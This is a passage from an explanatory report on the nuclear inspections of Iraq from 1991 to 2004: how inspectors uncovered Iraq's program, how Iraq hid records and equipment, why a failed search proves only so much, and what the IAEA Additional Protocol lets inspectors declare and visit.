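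The inspectors spent much of the summer checking this account. Iraqi scientists now gave them drawings of the calutrons, held seminars on them, and helped recover the parts, most of which were buried at scattered sites in the desert. Iraq had tried to blow some of them up, but the magnets were too thick for its explosives. The teams also confirmed the plutonium experiments, which Dillon and Baute cite as one reason for Resolution 707.

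On July 18, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any state. The five nuclear-weapon states drafted the resolution, *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), based on a report by Blix. Holding and processing nuclear material without reporting it was itself a breach, so the Board did not have to show that Iraq wanted a bomb. Inspectors did not yet have a document proving that Iraq had worked on weapons.

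### September: the documents and the parking lot

Iraq had been moving its program records since the inspections began, and inspectors had found almost no documents at any research or production site. In September, Kay led a team of 45 to Baghdad specifically to find the records.

At dawn on September 23, the team arrived unannounced at a design center in the city. It found metal trunks full of technical reports on the nuclear program, some of them about weapons. Iraqi officials took the trunks by force and returned them about six hours later, after removing the reports on weapon development. But several inspectors had already hidden papers in their clothes. One of the papers was a progress report for the first half of 1990, which identified Al Atheer as the plant that would develop and produce nuclear weapons. Later analysis found that the trunks had held about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical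 reports the program issued.

The next day, the team searched the program's headquarters, across the street from hotels that inspection teams had been using for months, and found its purchasing and personnel records. Iraqi forces would not let the inspectors take the documents out of the parking lot. The inspectors refused to leave without them and stayed there for four days, while television crews broadcast the standoff around the world. While there, they read some documents to their own headquarters over the telephone and photographed others, so Iraq could no longer suppress everything by seizing the originals. On September 28, the two sides agreed that both could copy the documents, and the team left. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna for analysis.

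The papers described an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material until it sustains an explosive chain reaction. Iraq had made basic calculations and had begun work on the explosive charges, the firing system and the device that supplies the first neutrons. Payrolls and organization charts showed a large, well-funded program but no finished bomb. Inspectors reported in November that, if Iraq's own account was accurate, it had not yet developed a workable design.

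At every stage, Iraq admitted little more than the inspectors could already prove. It continued to deny having a weapons program for three weeks after the seizure. On October 14 it admitted to weapons research, and a week later it conceded that it had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose.

### What led to each discovery

| Discovery | What led to it | What inspectors added on the ground |
|---|---|---|
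| Calutron enrichment (May–June) | Defector's account | Photographs of Tarmiya and evidence of oversized power supplies |
| Hidden calutron parts (June) | Overhead images of buried discs and trucks | Close photographs of the convoy |
| Unreported uranium and plutonium work (July) | Iraq's third declaration, after the truck chase | Measurements, site visits and interviews |
| Weapon design (September) | Intelligence tip, reportedly from a defector | The program's own technical reports |
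| Purpose of Al Atheer (September–October) | Progress report seized in Baghdad | Repeated visits and questioning, then Iraq's admission |
| Foreign purchasing network (autumn) | Purchasing records seized in Baghdad | Examination of imported machines |

In the last case, an invoice alone proved little, because much of the imported equipment also had ordinary industrial uses. But inspectors found machine tools and a welder with special fittings for making centrifuge parts, which left little doubt about why Iraq had bought them.

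Physical samples did not guide the search for the trucks. The IAEA was still analyzing its first samples in July and warned that damage at Tuwaitha might make some results inconclusive. In November, the IAEA reported finding uranium enriched to 93% that probably did not come from Iraq's enrichment program. Iraq denied ever having made or acquired such uranium, and the inspectors could not yet explain the finding.

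### The use of national intelligence

Most of these discoveries began with information that only governments could provide. Using it was a sharp break with the IAEA's prewar policy of avoiding intelligence agencies. Governments gave the Action Team edited versions of what they knew, and they had good reason to be cautious. An Iraqi physicist had once served as an IAEA inspector, according to the Middle East Policy Council, and Iraq used what he learned about the agency's methods.

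Dillon and Baute complain that governments guard information jealously even when someone else could use it better. The overhead images support their point, because analysts could see discs and trucks but inspectors had to get close to show what the objects were. The tip about the Baghdad documents was equally useless to anyone without the right to enter the building. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reports that, according to a Pentagon official, a recent defector had identified the building and the room. Davis and Kay say only that the target "had been known for some time".

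Relying on a few governments also exposed the team to those governments' mistakes. The first inspectors had gone to Tarmiya to look for centrifuges on the basis of intelligence. In October the seventh team visited several new sites designated by UNSCOM, only one of which could plausibly have been useful to the weapons program. These errors did limited harm because the inspectors could check leads by visiting the sites, but the visits could not make up for leads that nobody supplied.

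### Destroying the program

Demolition began in October 1991, before the inspectors fully understood the program. Iraqi workers carried it out under IAEA supervision. At Tuwaitha they poured concrete into the sealed boxes used for handling radioactive material. Iraq resisted the demolition of Al Atheer, which began only in April 1992 after another diplomatic confrontation. By the end of June, explosives had leveled its production buildings, and workers had filled its test bunker with concrete and scrap iron.

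Most of the work was complete by November 1992. The IAEA reports excerpted by the FAS list more than 50,000 square meters of floor space, 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. Dillon and Baute count more than 2,500 items.

Removing the reactor fuel took longer. The first fresh fuel left Iraq in November 1991, but the used fuel was highly radioactive and harder to transport. The last shipment went to Russia in February 1994. By then, the IAEA had removed all the weapon-usable material it knew of. About a year and a half later, it learned of Iraq's 1990 plan to turn the reactor fuel into a bomb.

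In September 1992, Zifferero told reporters that the program was "at zero now" (Los Angeles Times, *Iraqi Nuclear Program Called Harmless*, 1992). He credited both the wartime bombing and the inspections. Two months earlier, Davis and Kay had suspected that Iraq was still hiding a centrifuge site, because the centrifuges it had handed over were much cruder than the materials it admitted importing. Iraq did not admit the role of Rashdiya, its centrifuge development center, until 1995.

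## Iraqi concealment after 1991 and the search for a complete account

Iraq hid Rashdiya and much else from inspectors who had the legal right to enter any building in the country. The fullest account of its methods comes from the Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-run team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and reported in 2004. The team relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, some of whom shifted blame onto people who had died or fled. Their accounts center on Hussein Kamel, who died in 1996, so they may have exaggerated his role.

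### Moving, destroying and denying

After Iraq's first declaration in April 1991, Kamel ordered the weapons programs to collect their technical documents and give them to the security services. Security men handled the nuclear papers separately, hiding them for a time at Duluiyah and Tarmiya and loading some into a railroad car that shuttled between Baghdad and western Iraq. The papers later went to an officer's house in Baghdad and, after he changed posts in 1993, to a safe house near the Republican Palace. Other units drove aluminum and special steel for centrifuges around the country in civilian trucks.

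In July 1991, after the inspections proved more thorough than Iraq expected, President Saddam Hussein ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq did not document the destruction. Its leaders had also decided not to declare the biological weapons program at all, and staff cleaned the buildings to remove every trace of it. Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser, later said that secretly destroying weapons had hurt Iraq as much as invading Kuwait.

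Early UNSCOM teams often announced a site 24 hours ahead, which gave Iraq time to take things out and bring them back afterwards. Iraqi intelligence also tried to work out where inspectors would go next so that staff could clean the site first. Its officers traveled with the inspection convoys, listened to the inspectors' radio traffic and tried to recruit inspectors with promises of future business.

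Iraqi staff revealed little. In 1996 a senior official offered to show the IAEA a file on foreign offers of nuclear help, but at later meetings he said the person in charge of it was on vacation or sick. In July 1997 the Iraqis told inspectors the file no longer existed. Until several months after the 2003 war, staff of the biological program kept to a false account of how they had moved and disposed of their bulk agent.

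Iraq called each of its declarations "full, final and complete", but tailored each one to what it thought the inspectors already knew. The Action Team's leader described this strategy to the Security Council in a November 1997 briefing, which Annan (1997) forwarded in *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General*. The IAEA told an Iraqi minister that information Iraq volunteered would count for much more than information inspectors had to extract. The minister instead asked for specific cases to answer.

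### Hussein Kamel and the farm documents

By the summer of 1995, Iraq was demanding an end to sanctions. On July 1 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. On July 17 Saddam threatened to stop cooperating with the UN unless it lifted the sanctions. Then, on August 9, Saddam's son-in-law Kamel fled to Jordan, probably because of a feud with one of Saddam's sons.

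Iraq's leaders feared that Kamel would tell the UN about the hidden papers. According to the Iraq Survey Group, an officer took the papers out of Baghdad in seven to nine trucks and, over nearly two days, had burned about a quarter of them when new orders came. Someone had thought of blaming Kamel for the concealment, so the trucks carried the remaining papers overnight to a chicken farm he owned, which the IAEA calls the Haider House farm. A second convoy brought the centrifuge metals.

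About an hour before Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, was due to leave Baghdad for Jordan to question Kamel, an Iraqi official invited him to see some documents at the farm. Inspectors there noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if somebody had thrown dirt over them to make them look long forgotten. Iraq's explanations of how it had found the papers were soon discredited. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February, and his relatives killed him within days.

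Iraq now admitted its 1990 plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel. It also released much more information about its centrifuges and the explosive part of its bomb design, according to the IAEA reports excerpted by the FAS. Several hundred pages from the farm described how Iraq's intelligence service had helped buy equipment for the program. Iraqi officials denied this until the IAEA showed them copies of their own documents.

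These disclosures changed the known history of the nuclear program much more than they changed the inventory of its physical remains. The IAEA finished most of the demolition in 1992. It later disposed of relatively few items, most of which Iraq handed over after Kamel's defection.

The biological disclosures were more serious. Iraq withdrew its July declaration and eventually admitted filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Its production plant at Al Hakam was still standing. According to the survey group's key findings, published with the volume *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq greatly expanded the plant between 1992 and 1994, while inspectors were working in the country. It used the production of biopesticide and single-cell protein, a feed ingredient, as cover. The UN had the plant's facilities destroyed in 1996.

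Iraq presented the farm documents as a sign of good faith, but they convinced UNSCOM that Iraq's top leaders had directed the deception. UNSCOM began searching for documents as well as weapons and inspecting places linked to senior leaders, which led to more confrontations.

### What the IAEA concluded in 1997 and 1998

In October 1997 the IAEA reported that it had a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's nuclear program. Its information about the plants, materials, purchases and research was consistent, and it found no significant discrepancies with Iraq's latest declaration. It had no indication that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon, had obtained more than a few grams of weapon-usable material beyond the reactor fuel already removed, or could still produce such material in useful amounts.

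The IAEA repeated these findings in August 1998, after a large search. Its monitoring group had made almost 1,500 inspections since August 1994, most of them without warning. In the last year it had visited about 180 locations, 66 of them for the first time. Together with UNSCOM, it had also made about 85 inspections of sites with equipment that could have been used in a weapons program, though there was no evidence of such work there. Some teams measured radiation from helicopters, and others regularly sampled Iraq's main rivers and lakes.

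In May 1997 Iraqi officials mentioned a government committee set up in June 1991 to minimize the consequences of Iraq's treaty violation. Jaffar said he needed permission to discuss it because Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz was its chairman. Iraq then insisted that the committee had never existed. The IAEA kept asking about it because such a body might still be directing concealment.

Inspectors also wanted to know what Iraq had done about a foreign offer to help with the bomb. Iraq's intelligence service had thought the offer genuine, and the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission had asked for samples. Iraq said it had taken the matter no further, which the IAEA could neither confirm nor refute. Iraq also could not produce documents showing when it had given up the program.

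The IAEA warned that finding "no indication" of prohibited items did not prove that none existed, and that it was prudent to assume Iraq had kept documents and samples of important components. It could not promise to detect weapon design on computers or a small group of centrifuges. Monitoring inside Iraq might also miss any weapon material the country bought abroad. The Action Team's leader told the Council that how much uncertainty to accept was a policy judgment.

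The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group quoted by the FAS, drew a harsher conclusion from the same gaps. It argued in 1998 that the IAEA had left important questions unanswered and that Iraq lacked only the nuclear material for a bomb. Iraq thought it had answered enough, and *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), from its National Monitoring Directorate, counted 573 nuclear inspections, not including routine monitoring, and 5,057 inspector-days.

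Later evidence supported the IAEA's judgment. After the invasion, the survey group found two cases of enrichment scientists keeping documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, in the hope of resuming work. These were the kind of small items the IAEA had said it might miss. The institute was right that Iraq had no usable material, but getting it had been the program's main and most expensive task.

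### Why UNSCOM was less certain

UNSCOM had no comparable picture of the biological program. In October 1997 it told the Security Council that Iraq's latest account was "incomplete" and contained "significant inaccuracies", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

Part of the difference in the two bodies' confidence was to be expected even if their inspectors were equally good, because they were looking for different things. Making weapon material takes large plants and tonnes of uranium, and inspectors can compare how much uranium a state bought with how much they find. Biological agents can be grown from a small sample, and an Iraqi official kept such samples until 2003 without inspectors finding them. The IAEA also had most of the nuclear program's technical reports, while Iraq had erased evidence of its biological work.

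Relations worsened from the autumn of 1997, when Iraq refused to work with American inspectors and then expelled them. The dispute stopped the IAEA's monitoring for 22 days. On August 5, 1998, Iraq suspended cooperation again. It still let the IAEA monitor sites in its routine declarations and take environmental samples, but it barred visits to other sites and any investigation of the past program. Apart from the sampling, this resembled the arrangement of the 1980s, when inspectors went only to sites Iraq had declared. The IAEA told the Council that it could now give much less assurance. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission* records that Iraq's decision stopped the commission's disarmament work.

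Iraq ended its remaining cooperation that autumn. In December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported on Iraqi obstruction, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for several days. Inspectors did not return for four years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*.

### The opposite error in 2002 and 2003

In 2002 the US government claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and an active nuclear weapons program. As evidence of the nuclear program, it cited documents about a uranium purchase from Niger and Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes, which it said were for enriching uranium. The documents turned out to be forgeries. The Week's *No nukes* reports that inspectors found the tubes were casings for artillery rockets, as Iraq had claimed.

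Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, after three months of work, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found "no evidence or plausible indications" of a revived nuclear weapons program. Inspectors had also found no chemical or biological stockpiles but could not account for some of Iraq's old ones, as the Arms Control Association notes. The United States and its allies invaded later that month.

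The survey group then searched the country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. In 2004 it concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991, and it found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the program. It also judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that he believed no stocks remained but could not completely rule them out, RFE/RL reported.

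The group judged that Saddam still hoped to rebuild some of these weapons after sanctions ended. But it found no written plan, and the skills of Iraq's nuclear scientists had declined. The governments that went to war were right that Saddam wanted such weapons, but they had claimed that Iraq already had them or was building them.

The CIA examined its own mistake in a secret review of January 2006, which the National Security Archive (2012), a research library in Washington, later obtained. The review found that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995, and that analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, according to a passage in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012). It also found, in a passage quoted by Time, that Iraq's habit of "cheat and retreat" made its later statements hard to believe.

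The analysts' suspicion was reasonable at first, because Iraq had kept even its plan for the reactor fuel secret for five years. But after 1995 many more searches found nothing, and the analysts gave this evidence too little weight.

### Why Iraq could not prove that it was telling the truth

When inspectors supervise the destruction of a weapon, they can identify it, count it and watch it being cut up. After a secret destruction, they have to reconstruct a balance:

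weapons remaining = weapons made or bought − weapons used − weapons destroyed

Iraq's word was often the only evidence for these numbers, and an error in any of them would look like a hidden weapon. Iraq declared 157 biological bombs, and the survey group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed at least 132. That left up to 25 unexplained, and the group was not sure that the figure of 157 was right either. The missing bombs could have been hidden, destroyed without leaving recognizable fragments, or never made.

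The nuclear inspectors had the same trouble on a smaller scale. According to IAEA (1997), they searched two sites south of Lake Tharthar to check Iraq's account of equipment it had secretly destroyed or hidden. Even after the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could not establish what had happened to one of two firing sets, the electronics that detonate a bomb's explosives.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that further admissions by Iraq made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, but that continued denial also kept them in place. The leadership's poor control over its subordinates made the choice between admission and denial harder. After Kamel's defection, Iraq threatened to execute scientists who kept documents, but outsiders could not know whether such orders were sincere.

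The survey group adds that Saddam wanted some doubt to remain because he thought it deterred Iran. Its evidence for this is mixed. One witness, the senior adviser Ali Hasan al-Majid, never gave the group substantial information, by its own account. Recordings captured in Iraq suggest that Saddam simply wanted to be believed. In them, he and other leaders maintain that they have nothing left and wonder whether inspectors will "roam for 50 years", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Chronology* (2011). Saddam may have wanted both to convince the UN and to worry Iran. Whatever he wanted, the missing records would have kept inspectors from confirming that nothing was left.

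### How much a failed search proves

Finding nothing is strong evidence if a search would probably have found the thing, and weak evidence if it would probably have missed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that a hidden program exists, and let *d* be the chance that inspectors would find it if it did. If inspectors find nothing, and assuming they never raise false alarms, the chance that the program exists becomes

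p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

All the numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. They are not estimates for Iraq.

| Invented case | Chance before the search | Chance of finding it if it exists | Chance after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large enrichment plant | 40% | 90% | 6% |
| A few centrifuge parts | 40% | 10% | 38% |
| Large plant, suspicious analyst | 90% | 90% | 47% |
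| Large plant, analyst who also thinks the state is very good at hiding things | 90% | 30% | 86% |

The same failed search nearly rules out the plant in the first row but hardly changes the odds for the centrifuge parts in the second. The IAEA could therefore be confident that Iraq had no large enrichment capability while assuming that it had kept some documents and components.

The last two rows show how past deception can mislead an analyst. A state that has lied before seems both more likely to be hiding something and better at hiding it. The second belief is more harmful because it lets the analyst dismiss every empty building as successful concealment. An analyst who holds it should have to say what kind of search would find anything hidden, and then accept the result if inspectors carry one out.

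The number of inspections matters less than where they take place. Ten independent searches that each have a 20% chance of success would together have about an 89% chance of finding a hidden plant. But the IAEA's visits to Tuwaitha in the 1980s all went to the same declared areas, so another hundred such visits would not have found Tarmiya. The inspections of the 1990s were much better evidence, because many were unannounced and some went to new places.

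Inspectors can also test their methods on things they know are there. The water surveys in Iraq picked up traces of radioactive isotopes from ordinary medical use, which showed that the method was sensitive. Even so, the IAEA did not claim that its monitoring would detect a small centrifuge plant.

A negative finding also becomes less reliable with time. By late 2002, four years had passed since the IAEA's last full search. Iraq could have started new work since then, but it was very unlikely to have finished it. In January 2001 the US Defense Department had estimated that Iraq would need at least five years and important foreign help to rebuild its ability to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, unless it obtained the material abroad.

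## What the Additional Protocol lets inspectors ask for and visit

The Additional Protocol supplements a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement. It requires the state to report much more about its nuclear work and gives inspectors access to many more places. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text, known as INFCIRC/540, on May 15, 1997. The text appears in the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

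Signing an additional protocol is voluntary, but a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that signs one must accept every measure in the model protocol. Who reports the information can vary. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998) reproduces the version that 13 European Union states signed. Under it, the governments report research and exports of equipment, while the European Atomic Energy Community reports mines and exempted material.

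### The expanded declaration

An ordinary safeguards agreement requires a state to report its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Article 2 of the protocol also requires reports on research, buildings, factories, mines and trade, and nearly every item it lists is a response to something Iraq had done. The state sends most of this information within 180 days of the protocol taking effect and updates it by May 15 each year.

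| Subject | What the state reports | Gap that Iraq exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Research without nuclear material | Location and general description of state-backed work on the fuel cycle | Iraq could develop enrichment machines in secret until it introduced uranium |
| Buildings | A map of each nuclear site, with the use of every building | Inspectors never saw most of Tuwaitha |
| Manufacturing (Annex I) | Location and scale of 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotors or calutrons | A centrifuge factory like Al Furat held no nuclear material |
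| Mines and ore plants | Location, status, capacity and national output | Iraq did not have to report the concentrate it made at Al Qaim for its own use |
| Uranium too impure for full safeguards | Stocks above 10 tonnes, including smaller stocks that add up to more than that | The IAEA could not follow uranium through its early processing |
| Exempted material | Quantities, uses and locations | Iraq extracted plutonium from exempted fuel |
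| Waste released from safeguards | Location of waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and 180 days' notice of further processing | No clear counterpart in Iraq |
| Exports (Annex II) | Type, quantity, destination and date for listed equipment, every quarter | The IAEA had no record of Iraq's equipment purchases |
| Ten-year plans | Approved plans for developing the fuel cycle | Iraq could build a plant without telling the IAEA what it was for |

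The duty to report research covers work on seven parts of the fuel cycle, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, but not basic science or medical or agricultural uses. For doubtful cases, the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggest asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help to develop one of the listed processes. If both answers are yes, the state should report the work, even if it consists only of computer simulations. A sample entry for an invented country, Ruritania, describes a study that a government laboratory has just begun on whether a laser method could be adapted to enrich uranium.

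The duty to report is weaker for private research that the state has no part in. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report such research, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain waste.

A state must list the buildings on each nuclear site, but it also sets the site's boundary when it describes a facility to the IAEA. The definition of a site includes buildings that provide essential services, but a state could still draw the boundary tightly. Article 2 partly makes up for this by letting the IAEA ask about places outside a site that may be connected with the work inside. An obvious example would be the workshops beyond the embankment at Tuwaitha, where inspectors concluded that Iraq had tested calutron magnets.

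When equipment is traded, the exporting country reports the sale, and the importing country confirms the delivery if the IAEA asks. A government that wants to hide a purchase therefore depends on the seller's government not reporting it.

A state that is building a bomb will leave its secret plants out of this declaration too. The declaration is still useful because the IAEA can compare it with purchase records, environmental samples and other information. The more a state has to declare, the more likely a false declaration is to conflict with that evidence. The Protocol also makes it a violation in itself to leave out a centrifuge factory, which states could legally do in the 1980s.

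### Where inspectors may go

The protocol calls the new visits "complementary access". Negotiators wanted a term that sounded less confrontational than "special inspection", according to *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004). Articles 4 to 6 set out where inspectors may go, why, and what they may do there.

| Place | Reason the IAEA needs | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | To make sure that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
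| Mines, ore plants, and places with impure uranium, exempted material or waste | To make sure that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take environmental samples, count and measure nuclear material, examine records |
| Decommissioned plants | To confirm that the state has removed or disabled the essential equipment | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
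| Declared research and manufacturing away from nuclear sites, and confirmed imports | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
| Anywhere else in the country | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if these leave the question open |

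Under the protocol, inspectors can enter a building on a nuclear site without grounds for suspicion. This is probably its largest gain, since inspectors at Tuwaitha had no routine way to request access to neighboring buildings. At locations without nuclear material, inspectors need a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it. Negotiators tried to define "question" and "inconsistency" but failed, so IAEA staff decide whether a question exists. Rosenthal and colleagues note that Brazil wanted to require a "significant" inconsistency. The other states refused because a government could then have contested any request by calling the inconsistency minor.

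Inspectors usually give 24 hours' written notice, stating the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. If they are already on a site for a routine inspection or to check a plant's design, they can ask to enter any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

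Whether inspectors give two hours' notice or 24 greatly affects what a state can hide. Two hours is enough to hide papers or a few small parts, but not to dismantle a row of calutrons. Iraq used a day's warning to empty buildings before the early UNSCOM inspections. Inspections at 24 hours' notice therefore work best for detecting things that are too large to move quickly or that leave traces.

The protocol also removes some administrative delays. States must issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so they need not apply before every trip. If a state does not reject a proposed inspector within three months, the IAEA can treat the inspector as accepted.

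Article 4 forbids the IAEA from checking the expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically". The text defines neither word, and Rosenthal and colleagues found that some delegations did not understand the difference between them. Some governments thought inspectors had been checking nuclear accounts too mechanically, without asking whether each check was worthwhile. The rule probably means that the IAEA may not check enough declared buildings and factories to reach a statistical conclusion about all of them, as it does with nuclear material. Inspectors choose where to go, which makes visits harder to predict, but some declared places may go unvisited for years.

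A state can also ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that could help others build weapons. Hirsch's examples are covering equipment and switching off computers. Article 7 forbids arrangements that would stop inspectors from establishing that nothing undeclared is present. Article 8 lets a state offer more access than the protocol requires. Article 9 allows sampling across wide areas, but only after the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

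### When a state cannot give access

The state must let inspectors into nuclear sites, mines, decommissioned plants and places with declared material. Elsewhere, a state that is "unable to provide such access" must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay. If the IAEA chose a place that the state had not declared, those means include sampling at adjacent locations.

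This exception exists mainly because some constitutions limit officials' power to enter private property. Hirsch argues that a government can invoke it only on the basis of such a fundamental law, not an ordinary statute. Under the legislation the United States was considering in 2004, officials would have asked the owner for consent and, if the owner refused, applied to a judge for a warrant. Hirsch expected refusals to be rare because international inspectors had visited private US plants hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and only one operator had withheld consent.

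Letting inspectors use adjacent locations instead also makes the exception harder to abuse. A state might plausibly cite an owner's privacy to keep inspectors out of one workshop, but not to keep them away from every street and field around it.

The protocol does not specify who decides whether a state is truly unable to give access. A serious dispute would go to the Board, which could find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board was reluctant to take that step with Iran at the time, and Hirsch thought such reluctance could waste much of what inspectors found.

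### From an odd export record to a sample

The IAEA's guidelines mention a second invented country, Uratopia. Suppose that in January a firm there ships twelve criticality-safe tanks to a chemical company in Ruritania. The design of these tanks prevents a chain reaction in liquids that contain plutonium or enriched uranium. Annex II lists the tanks as equipment for reprocessing plants.

Uratopia must report the export within 60 days of the end of the quarter, so the report may reach Vienna as late as May 30. IAEA analysts compare it with Ruritania's declaration, which mentions no reprocessing research or plans for a plant. They ask Ruritania to confirm the import, and it has another 60 days, until July 29, to reply.

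Ruritania confirms the delivery but says that the company stores ordinary acids in the tanks. The IAEA asks Ruritania why the company needed such specialized equipment. The protocol sets no deadline for the answer. The answer is unconvincing, so the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice and sends inspectors to the company. Because Ruritania has confirmed the import, the inspectors can look around, take samples and examine the shipping records. They find no tanks. According to the records, the company sent them to a warehouse in another town.

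Ruritania has declared nothing at the warehouse, so at first inspectors may only collect environmental samples there. They wipe surfaces and send the swipes to a laboratory. Analysis takes months, according to *IAEA Safeguards: Dealing preventively with non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2008), a paper by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department. Traces of freshly separated plutonium would be strong evidence of undeclared reprocessing. Clean swipes would not explain what happened to the tanks, so inspectors could then look around the warehouse and measure radiation.

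The 24-hour notice is therefore a small part of a process that could take most of a year. The IAEA can move faster by requesting a visit before asking for an explanation, if the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. It still cannot draw conclusions until the state has had a chance to explain.

Ruritania could instead have denied receiving the tanks. The IAEA would then have an inconsistency between the denial and Uratopia's report. But the company's premises would count as an undeclared place, where inspectors may at first only take samples, so the rules give a dishonest importer some reason to deny a purchase.

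### The protocol applied to Iraq in 1989

Iraq ratified an Additional Protocol in 2012 (Carnegie Endowment 2012). The judgments below assume that Iraq and its suppliers' governments had instead each ratified one before 1989, that the IAEA used its new rights actively, and that Iraq lied in its declarations, as it did in 1991. They are inferences from the protocol's text and from what inspectors later found.

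| Site or purchase | Would the protocol have exposed it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories at Tuwaitha | Probably | Inspectors could enter any building at two hours' notice |
| Al Qaim | Probably | Iraq would have had to report it, and did so in April 1991 while still hiding Tarmiya |
| Al Jesira | Possibly | Export reports on its foreign machinery might have led inspectors to uranium traces |
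| Tarmiya | Only with a tip | Iraq would not have declared it |
| Ash Sharqat | Probably not | It had no enrichment machines or uranium, and Iraqi workers built it |
| Rashdiya | Probably not | Inspectors with much wider rights did not learn its role until 1995 |
| Al Furat | Probably not | It was unfinished and held no uranium |
| Al Atheer | Probably not | The declaration does not cover weapon design, and there was no uranium to detect |
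| Specially made enrichment parts | Some of them | Governments can report only the exports they know about |
| Rough iron castings, machine tools and vacuum parts | No | They had ordinary industrial uses |

The case for the protocol is strongest at Tuwaitha, where every part of the weapons program began, according to a former inspector in PNNL's interviews. Inspectors on a routine visit could have asked to see the laboratory with the 7.4-megawatt power supply, and Iraq could not have removed large magnets in two hours. Swipes from several other buildings would probably have detected undeclared uranium.

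But Iraq would have known these rules when it planned the program. It might have set up its laboratories somewhere else from the start, at greater cost and without the equipment and staff already at Tuwaitha. The protocol would almost certainly have denied Iraq a convenient hiding place, but it is less certain that inspectors would have discovered the program.

Tarmiya is harder to judge. At least one government suspected the site before the war, but its evidence would probably not have justified a special inspection. Under the protocol, inspectors need only a question about the completeness of Iraq's declaration, so the same evidence might have been enough for a visit. They would first have taken samples. If they had come before Iraq processed any uranium there, the samples would have been clean, but the inspectors could then have looked around the site.

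A visit to Tarmiya in 1989 might not have revealed what the building was for, since the inspectors who toured the site in May 1991 could not explain what they saw. But it would at least have shown that Iraq's account of the building made no sense, and the IAEA could have kept asking about it.

Rashdiya is the clearest evidence of the protocol's limits. Iraq hid the center's role from the Action Team for four years, even though the team had much wider rights than the protocol gives inspectors. Inspectors with fewer rights would probably not have found the center sooner unless a supplier or a defector had revealed it.

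The protocol's export reports would cover only some of what Iraq got from abroad. Iraq chose calutrons partly because no export control list covered their main equipment. The protocol's lists now include that equipment, so a supplier's government would have to report specially designed parts, but not rough castings that Iraqi factories finished themselves. German suppliers also gave Iraq secret centrifuge drawings, which would not have to be reported because they are not equipment, and parts that the German government may not have known about. The Board can add items to the lists, and changes take effect after four months, but a state can still look for a method that is not yet listed.

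During the negotiations, the United States argued that powers limited to known nuclear sites would leave the IAEA "fighting the last war", as Rosenthal and colleagues record. The final text covers undeclared sites, but it gives inspectors their strongest powers at declared ones.

### What states can still keep to themselves

A state could fully meet its duty to declare fuel-cycle research without mentioning research on the bomb itself. Iraq's 1990 plan to build a weapon from reactor fuel included making the explosive assembly, choosing and building a test site, and studying how to deliver the weapon, according to FAS. None of this work belongs to the seven parts of the fuel cycle that the protocol covers. Goldschmidt cites a 2008 commission on the IAEA's future, which argued that the agency's existing authority should extend to looking for signs of weapon development.

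The protocol also does not require states to report dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary uses. Much of what Iraq bought was dual-use. The omission is understandable, because reporting every machine tool and vacuum pump would bury the IAEA in innocent transactions, but it means a capable state can buy ordinary tools and make the specialized parts at home. The state has to declare a factory that makes centrifuge rotors, but Goldschmidt notes that the IAEA has no routine way to learn where the finished equipment goes. The IAEA also does not learn what becomes of sensitive parts from decommissioned plants.

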